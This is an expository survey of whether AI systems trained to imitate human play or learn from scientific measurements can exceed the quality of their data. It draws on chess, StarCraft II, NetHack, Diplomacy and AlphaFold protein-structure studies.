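Lichess ratings can be read like Elo ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average as 1,525, with one player in ten above 2,000. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts the median grandmaster at 2,730 in blitz, a fast form of the game.

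### Capping the skill in the data

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the averaging bound, also ran this test. They made three training sets from about a billion Lichess games played in 2023, limiting the sets to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. On each set they trained a 50-million-parameter network, with the same general design as a language model, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They gave the networks neither the board position nor the rules. The records included the result of each game, but training did not favour the winner's moves over the loser's. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

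Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three reduced strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. With a 500-point lead, the network capped at 1,000 would win about 95% of its games against the best player in its training data. The network capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap. The networks outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

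This refutes the strictest form of the quality argument, that a network trained only to copy people can never beat all of them. But the gain was only a few hundred points. It brought the networks to about the level of an average Lichess user, more than 1,200 points below the median grandmaster.

### Which mistakes a vote removes

Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the right move half the time and otherwise plays a wrong move that the other two never play. A network that copies them equally gives the right move a probability of 50% and each wrong move about 17%. At temperature 1 it is right half the time, like the players, and at a temperature near zero it is always right. It would still be right every time at that temperature if each player were wrong 60% of the time, because the right move would have a probability of 40% and each wrong move only 20%.

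Now suppose that all three players fall for the same trap 55% of the time. The wrong move is then the most common one, so a network near temperature zero always plays it, even though the players found the right move 45% of the time. Playing the most common move removes scattered mistakes, but it makes the network repeat shared ones every time.

The temperature therefore has to be low, and the players' errors have to differ. Zhang and colleagues checked the effect of temperature by having Stockfish judge the moves of the network capped at 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but the improvement was concentrated in a few positions, where it could exceed five points. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably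 for a while and then blundering. If they blunder in different places, the vote removes most of the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why the network capped at 1,500 failed by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the set capped at 1,000 and least in the set capped at 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that this relationship does not hold between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players.

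This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measure mostly covers openings and endgames. Varied moves also don't necessarily mean varied mistakes, since a position may have several good moves. Both successful networks stopped near 1,500, so another possible explanation is that a small network playing without being shown the board reaches roughly that level regardless of whose games it is trained on. Training the same network on the games of much stronger players would help distinguish these explanations.

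### Specialists and combined knowledge

Voting treats the players as interchangeable. Abreu and colleagues used their invented world of people and places to study the other two routes, in which a model picks the right specialist or combines what several specialists know.

To test the specialist route, they divided the world's facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert good knowledge of some clusters and poor knowledge of others. They also varied how closely the experts kept to their own subjects. With enough experts who kept close to their subjects, GPT-2 came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. These conditions were generous, because by their formula even the loosest setting made an expert five times as likely to mention a fact they were certain to have right as one they were certain to have wrong, and real writers may be less selective.

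Combining knowledge was much harder. The test questions took two steps, and no single expert knew both. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know, a language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of such examples, but the experts could supply only a limited number. Rewording the one-step facts in various ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because the model then needed only to recall two facts that some expert had stated. So combining knowledge in this way requires data that shows facts being combined, as well as the separate facts.

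Some specialisation probably occurs in chess too, since people choose openings they have studied, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Picking the right specialist also helps at temperature 1, and none of their networks passed its cap at that setting.

### Students of a rating band and of an engine

Maia, a family of networks from a project led at the University of Toronto, provides a second test. Its makers wanted opponents that were human-like rather than strong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess players from the 1100s to the 1900s, each trained on 12 million games. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' networks, Maia takes the board position as input. It does no search and plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, which amounts to a temperature of zero.

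ChessBench, a dataset from Google DeepMind, also starts with Lichess games but replaces the human moves with an engine's scores. To build it, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) took the positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores. The network plays the move with the highest predicted score, again without search.

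| Student | Teacher | Teacher's rating | Student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Lichess players | 1,100–1,199 | 1,459 and 1,487 (blitz, at different times) |
| Maia 1900 | Lichess players | 1,900–1,999 | 1,751 (rapid) |
| Largest ChessBench network | Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 2,299 |

The Maia ratings come from the bots' public Lichess accounts and from *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), which gives the figure of 1,487. The ChessBench ratings come from a tournament among programs. Only the comparison within each row means much, and even that is rough for Maia because its opponents are whoever chooses to play a bot.

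Maia 1100 plays about 350 points above the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare it to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out each other's odd mistakes. They wrote that every Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on, but Maia 1900 is now rated below its band. In a Lichess post, *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a user was surprised to find the two bots within 200 points of each other, although the players they learned from were about 800 apart. Maia thus shows much the same pattern as the capped networks, in which voting helped a lot when the players were weak and did little or nothing when they were stronger. Maia sees the board, so playing without seeing it can't be the whole explanation for this pattern.

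Maia also shows that players share many of their mistakes. The project's research group, CSSLab (2020), points out that if weak players mixed good moves with random blunders, no network could learn to play in the style of a 1,100-rated player. But even when a player gives away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the Maia models predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1,500. A Maia trained on weaker players will make that mistake every time the position comes up.

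A network that imitates weak play may hold knowledge that its moves don't show. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, a later version in which a single network takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers selected positions where it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy, almost regardless of the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the last layer to output the best move, accuracy at the lowest settings rose from 14% to 83%. But Maia-2 had learned from players at every level, including those above 2,000, and the selected positions were ones it could already solve. The result therefore shows that a model's behaviour can understate its knowledge, but not that a network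 can learn strong chess from weak players alone.

### A student that stayed below its engine

The ChessBench network learned from the same sort of human games as Maia, but it became far stronger because its training targets came from Stockfish. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The lower rating in the table is the one to compare with Stockfish's, because both come from the same tournament. In that tournament, the network was rated 412 points below Stockfish, which corresponds to winning about 9% of games against it.

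Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two ratings differ so much. People resign lost positions while bots play on, people and bots rarely play each other, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested the same network against Stockfish at various strengths and estimated its rating at 2,682, which again shows how much a rating depends on the opponents.

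Ruoss and colleagues also argue for a ceiling, writing that training on an engine's judgments is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine. Their results are consistent with this but don't show that the data was the limit, because the network has to estimate in one step what Stockfish works out by searching, and bigger networks did better. In smaller trials, a network trained to predict a score for every legal move solved 83% of a set of puzzles, compared with 66% for one trained to predict only Stockfish's top choice. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the larger number of examples that scoring every move provides.

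A better network has since narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a fixed set of games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself with search. Without search, their network reached 2,466 on a scale that sets the ChessBench network at 2,299. That is still well below the 2,858 that an older Leela, searching 400 positions per move, scored in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. When Monroe and colleagues used their network in Leela's search, the engine was more than 100 points stronger than it was with an older network of about the same size. Versions of Leela with networks of this design later won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

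### Strong models with weak teachers

In all these experiments, the student starts untrained. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, tested students that already had more knowledge than their teachers. The researchers trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The tasks included 22 language datasets and a set of chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. The weak model was trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 with its single most likely move, right or wrong.

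The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher solves 40% of puzzles and the student would solve 80% after training on correct answers, a student that solves 60% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which tested the same kinds of task, reports that the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, the share was high when teacher and student were close in ability and fell as the student grew stronger.

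So a student can outperform the source of its labels even when that source is a single model rather than a crowd. But the extra ability may not have come from the labels. Burns and colleagues' models had already seen chess games in pretraining, and the weak labels may mainly have shown them which task to perform. Strong models could also overfit to the labels, learning the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. The experiment counts against the idea that the final set of examples caps a model's ability, but it provides little evidence about whether all the data the model has seen sets a cap.

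### How well language models play

General-purpose language models learn from text that includes many chess games, some played by grandmasters and engines, but for years the models played far below that level. The strongest early one was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, which Ruoss and colleagues rated at 1,755. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) points out that it predicted each move directly, without any written reasoning. GPT-4, though more capable in most respects, struggled at the time to finish a game without making an illegal move.

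Models that reason in writing before they answer did badly at first. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues estimated a rating of about 758 for the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting. In *ChessArena* (2025), no language model won a game against Maia 1100.

Progress since then has been fast. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament among ten leading models of February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished 316 points ahead of o3. By October, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. The scales in these studies differ, and Bhaskar and colleagues' ratings rest on only 32 games per model. But within about a year, the best general models went from losing to an imitation of weak club players to playing better than nine in ten Lichess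 users. They were still about 500 points below the median grandmaster. Their training text very probably included many grandmaster games, so the best chess in the data was not what limited them. These models also had reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their improvement doesn't show what imitation alone can achieve.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a small model, QUEEN, that plays chess and explains its moves. They first trained it on 15,000 explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol, filtered to remove bad moves, and it reached a rating of 1,782, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's. QUEEN then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it explained a position and the positions that its top three moves led to. Another language model merged these explanations into a better one, and QUEEN trained on the result if Stockfish rated the new line no worse than the old one. QUEEN's final rating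 was 2,697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's and close to the median grandmaster's.

However, QUEEN had help from systems much stronger at chess than GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the checks by Stockfish, it contained a copy of a Leela network, which is near superhuman even without search. QUEEN never played as well as that network does, and without it, QUEEN fell to the bottom of the scale. It also did not need a language model to teach it. When the researchers replaced Sol's explanations with templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written rules, the resulting model was about 150 points stronger at the same stage of training.

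## StarCraft II, NetHack and Diplomacy: games that need human or scripted examples

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player without training on human games, but the same approach failed in StarCraft II, the game DeepMind took on next. StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. They play in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and had to take thousands of actions before the game was won or lost.

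Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error gets stuck. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will get worse results when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to get a long sequence of steps right by luck before aircraft improved its results, so it keeps using ground units.

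### Imitation first, then a league

AlphaStar therefore began with imitation. For each of the game's three races (sides with different units), a network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games. The players were all rated above 3,500 on the game's scale, roughly the top 22%. The networks then trained on 16,000 winning games from players rated above 6,200. In anonymous online games against people, they averaged a rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players.

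That figure does not measure the ceiling on imitation, because the networks finished about 2,500 points below the players whose games they trained on last, a gap at which the weaker side almost never wins. Tesauro's expert-trained backgammon networks also fell far short of the experts they copied. At this stage, Vinyals and colleagues mainly wanted networks that could play many different strategies, rather than the strongest possible ones.

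DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with reinforcement learning for 44 days. Plain self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. To prevent this, DeepMind trained twelve programs at once in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents. Three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" to find strategies that no program in the league could counter.

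In half of its games, a main agent *A* met a past player *B*, chosen with probability proportional to

(1 − P(*A* beats *B*))ᵖ

where *p* is a positive number. If *p* is 2, *A* meets an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and it never meets one it always beats. The main agents therefore spent most of these games on their worst match-ups.

The final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. This is about professional level, since Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project, averaged 6,336. An earlier AlphaStar had won all ten games in two matches against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, but under looser limits on its speed and its view of the map. Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version. AlphaStar far outplayed its own imitation stage, but unlike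 AlphaGo Master in Go, it did not show that it could beat the best players in its data.

DeepMind also measured what the human games contributed, in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and less training.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
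| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, meant for beginners, scores 418. Without human games, AlphaStar was worse than that opponent. In the middle rows, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the program was free to drift away from human play, but 604 when training kept steering it back. A good starting point was not enough, because without that steering the program abandoned strategies before it had learned to use them well.

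DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in a game like StarCraft II. This is almost the reverse of a ceiling argument, since it makes human data a requirement for high performance. The experiment supports the claim for one method and one amount of training, and a much longer run might have turned out differently.

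### Copying one expert in Atari and NetHack

AlphaStar's imitators were too weak to show whether a teacher's skill sets a limit. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, tested this much more directly. For each of eight Atari video games, they trained an expert program by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion examples of its play, and trained networks of many sizes to copy it. With the best choice of network size and amount of data, the average score *R* rose smoothly with the computing power *C* spent on training:

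*R* = 1 / (*aC*^γ + *b*)

Here *a*, *b* and γ are constants fitted to the results, and γ is negative. As *C* grows, the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at 1/*b*. In the Atari games, that level was the expert's average score. The copies had already reached it in every game except Space Invaders, and the researchers did not expect more computing power to take them further.

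In this experiment, the measured performance of the copies did not exceed that of the experts they imitated. Unlike the capped chess networks, each copy learned from only one expert, so there was no vote among several experts to remove that expert's mistakes. The ceiling was sometimes above human level, since the expert for the game Breakout was superhuman and its copies matched it.

Tuyls and colleagues infer that a better expert would raise the ceiling and a worse one would lower it. This is very plausible, but their evidence comes from comparing different games. Copying a strong and a weak expert in the same game would have been a cleaner test.

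The result was different for NetHack, a 1987 dungeon-exploration game. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising moves is of little use. AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules, was then the strongest NetHack program. It averages about 17,000 points, compared with about 127,000 for human players. A model trained to imitate AutoAscend on up to 55 billion recorded steps scored 7,784, beating the previous best of 4,504 for training on recorded games alone. But the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score, so on this forecast no amount of extra computing power would bring such a model up to AutoAscend's level.

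One likely reason is that the copy lacked some of the information AutoAscend used. AutoAscend tracks events from much earlier in the game and checks its inventory, and earlier imitators often could do neither. Giving the networks a longer record of past steps, up to about 4,000, improved their predictions considerably, and adding the inventory also helped. The lower plateau in NetHack may therefore come from this missing information as well as any limit set by AutoAscend's skill.

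Reinforcement learning can lift the limit, at least in simpler settings. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a performance "ceiling" on pure imitation, which arises because the imitator gets no signal about which of the expert's habits are mistakes. The paper's program compares its own results with the expert's and stops following the expert where it can do better. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner with no expert to learn from, though that is not the margin by which it beat the expert. In NetHack, combining imitation with reinforcement learning had not yet been enough, and the best system that did so scored 10,588, well below AutoAscend.

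### Diplomacy without human games

In Diplomacy, a board game set on a map of Europe, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit attacking alone usually fails, so players need allies whose units will support theirs, although only one player can win. Players negotiate before each turn in the full game, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk and have to work out each other's intentions from moves. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system gives each player a share proportional to the square of their centre count, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

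A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, and earlier programs had relied on human games to find sensible ones. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a program called DORA that learned without human games. During self-play, it took its best candidate orders, randomly changed those of a few neighbouring units, and kept any change that improved the expected result. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

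DORA also learned the seven-player game from scratch. In tests, one copy of DORA played against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and one copy of SearchBot played against six copies of DORA.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
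| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Each program did badly as the outsider. The last two rows are the most informative, because the two DORAs differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet neither could play well among copies of the other.

This is because players have to coordinate, and there are many ways to do it. Suppose two allies want to attack a third player. One unit has to attack and the other has to support it, and the two orders must match exactly. It may not matter which unit does which, so a group can settle on either arrangement. A player who has learned the other one will keep issuing orders that fail.

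Chess and Go are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee no longer holds once players need to cooperate, as they do in Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that self-play alone may then fail with human partners, even with infinite computing power and memory. For example, programs that invented their own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

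The coverage version of the ceiling argument is hard to dispute for Diplomacy. The game's rules do not determine which conventions people follow, so no amount of reasoning from the rules will reveal them.

### Self-play that stays close to human play

Starting from human games does not solve the problem by itself, because the program drifts away from human habits as it trains. The 2022 team's solution was to penalise it for drifting. A network first learns to imitate human players, which gives each move *a* a probability τ(*a*). When the program plans, it estimates the value *Q*(*a*) of each move and chooses moves with probability

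π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where λ controls how closely it follows people. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the second is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the program picks the better move about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it does so about 94% of the time.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values but uses a low one itself. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others and is mostly free to choose the strongest reply. In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. An agent that started from human games but then trained without the penalty scored 15%, barely above DORA's 13%.

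The team then held a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who weren't told which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it played at least at expert level, and DORA was clearly below that level.

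*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Diplodocus, despite staying close to human play, repeatedly found plans that experienced players would usually avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. A player quoted there says it "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the no-press game.

Cicero, also from Meta, applied a similar method to the full game with negotiation. For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. They make a ceiling argument themselves, writing that ordinary language-model training would teach Cicero to imitate those messages but not to outperform them. They therefore had a planning system choose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model then wrote a message to fit the plan. Experts rated 37% of these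 messages as notably good compared with an average player's, against 21% for a plain language model. This comparison shows that the plans helped, but it does not test whether a plain imitator could have outperformed the people it copied.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tuned a language model for the no-press version of the game, still treated Cicero as the state of the art.

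### Three uses of human data

Human data served as a starting point for exploration, a limit on programs that only imitated it, and a record of players' conventions. In at least some games, other methods can replace it as a starting point. DORA learned two-player Diplomacy without it. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat professionals in 2019 after training by self-play, although its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand and simplified some of the rules. More recently, a program called Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself to play Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. It beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws (Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026)). A game can therefore have hidden information and a huge number of possibilities without requiring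 human examples.

Examples limit a program's ability only while it has nothing else to learn from. Training it on a game's score as well does not guarantee that it will match the human or script that produced the examples, as results in NetHack show.

Conventions are the hardest thing to learn without human examples. By 2022, researchers had built programs that could cooperate with people without learning from human data, but only in simplified settings. General-purpose language models offer another route, because pretraining has already taught them English and a great deal about human behaviour. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had such models play the full game without any special training. Larger models generally scored higher, although between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid. Their opponents were six copies of a small language model, so the results don't show how well they would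 cooperate with people.

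## Protein structure and weather: learning from measurements of nature

A network that copies human players' moves can inherit their limits. Measurements of nature don't record anyone's choices, but a model trained on them may still inherit their errors, and it may fail on cases that nobody measured. It also can't replace the data with self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, because there is no quick way to check whether a predicted protein shape is right. The ceiling argument in these fields is therefore mostly about whether the data covers enough cases, and less about how accurate the data is.

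### A library of known shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years, and researchers deposit the results in a public library called the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Reading a protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain, is far easier. By 2021 biologists knew billions of sequences but had worked out the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

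In principle, biologists could derive the missing structures from facts they already have. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, credit Christian Anfinsen with showing in 1973 that a protein's sequence determines its structure. But calculating the structure from physics took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. It was unclear whether a program could instead learn the connection from solved examples, and whether there were enough of them.

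Zhang and Skolnick (2005), in *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved*, argued that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) already held enough structures to solve the problem, at least for proteins that fold as a single compact unit. The PDB then held about 23,000 structures, and the share of new ones with a new overall fold had dropped from 27% in 1995 to 5% in 2001. They took 1,489 proteins of up to 200 amino acids and removed each one's close relatives from the library. In every case, they still found a protein with a similar shape, although on average only 13% of the matched amino acids were the same. Their program then cut up the two best matches and reassembled the pieces. The best of five models for each protein was on average 2.25 ångströms from the true structure, about 1.6 times the width of a carbon atom.

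However, they found the matches by comparing the library with the true structure, which nobody making a real prediction would have. This showed that the library contained the necessary pieces, but not that anyone could pick them out from the sequence alone. They acknowledged this by writing that the problem could "in principle" be solved. The result also depended on their method, since a widely used program that started from the same matches was off by an average of 3.74 Å.

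*How Many Protein-Protein Interactions Types Exist in Nature?* (2012) came nearest to an opposing estimate, though for proteins that bind to each other. It calculated that the PDB held fewer than half of the ways proteins fit together, and that filling the gap would take roughly another 25 years. It agreed that the library of single folds was nearly complete. The paper can't be scored as a ceiling argument because it estimated only coverage and didn't claim that programs would fail on the missing half.

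### How AlphaFold 2 learned from the library

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 provided the method Zhang and Skolnick had lacked for getting from a protein's sequence to its shape. It first looks up related sequences in other organisms, which contain indirect evidence about structure. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that vary together across many species probably lie close together. DeepMind assembled one database of 2.2 billion sequences for this purpose.

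The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly revises each entry using the others. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, and the network's design makes such constraints easy to apply. A second part of the network then positions each amino acid in space. The whole process runs several times, each starting from the previous result.

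DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to April 2018. It also hid parts of the related sequences and trained the network to fill them in. Then it used the network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch. Three-quarters of the new network's training examples came from these predictions and the rest from the PDB, and the new network was considerably more accurate.

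This method avoided circularity because the two networks had different tasks. The first predicted each structure from the full set of related sequences. The second had to reproduce that prediction from a reduced set, and often from only a section of the protein. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way when it was trained to predict, without searching, the moves that a search had found.

The main test was CASP, a competition held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures are solved but unpublished, and entrants have three weeks to predict the structures. The paper adds that these proteins are harder than a random sample of new ones. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best of 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 protein chains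 that were newer than its training data and had no close match in it, and the median error was 1.46 Å.

Zhang and Skolnick were largely right, although nobody has tested their exact claim. AlphaFold 2 learned from 14 more years of structures than they had, and it also needed protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences from soil, seawater and similar sources, the average CASP score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. The limited stock of solved structures was enough because the network also used a much larger stock of sequences to guide its predictions.

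### Predictions better than a measurement

PDB structures contain errors. Most of the structures AlphaFold learned from come from crystals, and biologists have long argued about how well a crystal represents a protein in a living cell. Chemists can check predictions without crystals by tying together amino acids that lie close to each other inside a cell and then identifying the pairs. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a study of human cells in which confident AlphaFold predictions agreed with 92% of the links within proteins that had no experimental structure. Experimental structures agree with 89% to 99% of such links.

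Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution, provides a more demanding comparison. One protein AlphaFold 2 appeared to fail on in CASP was T1029, for which the best prediction from any entrant scored only 45 out of 100. But the measured structure turned out to be wrong, because the experimenters had left out many signals from their NMR data. When they redid the analysis, the new structure closely resembled AlphaFold 2's.

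They had used the predictions to guide the new analysis, so the resemblance proves little by itself. But Fowler and Williamson (2022), in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, used a separate test that compares how rigid each part of a structure should be with how rigid the NMR signals show it to be. By this measure, AlphaFold 2's structure was much better than the original and slightly better than the corrected one.

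Fowler and Williamson then compared predictions with NMR structures for 904 human proteins. On a 200-point scale, AlphaFold 2 scored at least 50 points higher than the NMR structure in 30% of cases and at least 50 points lower in 2%. Its structures mostly had more of the hydrogen bonds that hold a protein together, and had them in the right places. But an NMR structure is a set of alternative models, and against the best model in each set, AlphaFold 2's average lead fell from 28 points to 2.

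Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* found that predictions for small, fairly rigid proteins fit the NMR data as well as, or better than, structures that experts built from the same data. *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* reports that in most cases the predictions fit nearly as well as the experts' structures, and sometimes better.

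This refutes the idea that a model trained on measurements must be less accurate than any measurement. It is weaker evidence about the quality version of the ceiling argument, because AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from crystal structures, and the structures it beat came from a different and generally less precise instrument. Errors in individual crystal structures probably average out over so many examples, as scattered mistakes did in chess, but these studies didn't test that. Experimental data can still bring predictions closer to crystal structures. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* reports a median difference of 1.0 Å between the two, which fell to 0.7 Å when researchers alternated between prediction and rebuilding the model to fit the experimental data. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues,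 2023) argues that the predictions do not replace experiments.

### Where the library runs thin

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 brings little improvement. It is also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with a different protein. Zhang and Skolnick's earlier program had the same problem. One of the two proteins it failed on had a long tail that interacts with a partner, and the program had no information about the partner.

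Proteins that take more than one shape cause a different problem. Jumper and colleagues trained the network to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. For a protein that switches between shapes, that may be the shape experimenters have captured most often. AlphaFold 3, a later version, made this kind of mistake with a protein kinase, a type of enzyme that many drugs target. It predicted the active shape when the enzyme was in its inactive one.

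That example comes from *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test of whether such programs memorise. Drug designers need to know how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket, and AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs predict the structure of the two together. The study tested four of these programs on 2,600 complexes released after the programs' training data ended in September 2021.

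For each complex, the researchers looked for the closest match in the training data. They scored similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket that the two complexes have in common by how well the two molecules overlap in position and chemistry. A training complex with 80% of the same pocket and a molecule that overlaps by half would score 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as successful if it placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position and got its contacts with the protein right.

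All four programs did better the more a complex resembled their training data, and did poorly on the least familiar ones. To check whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder, the researchers ran a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a molecule into a fixed pocket, and gave it the true shape of the pocket. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically unusual. The researchers also tried a crude method that took the most similar training complex and put the new molecule where the old one had been. This came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes, although it had the unfair advantage of being given the best complex to copy.

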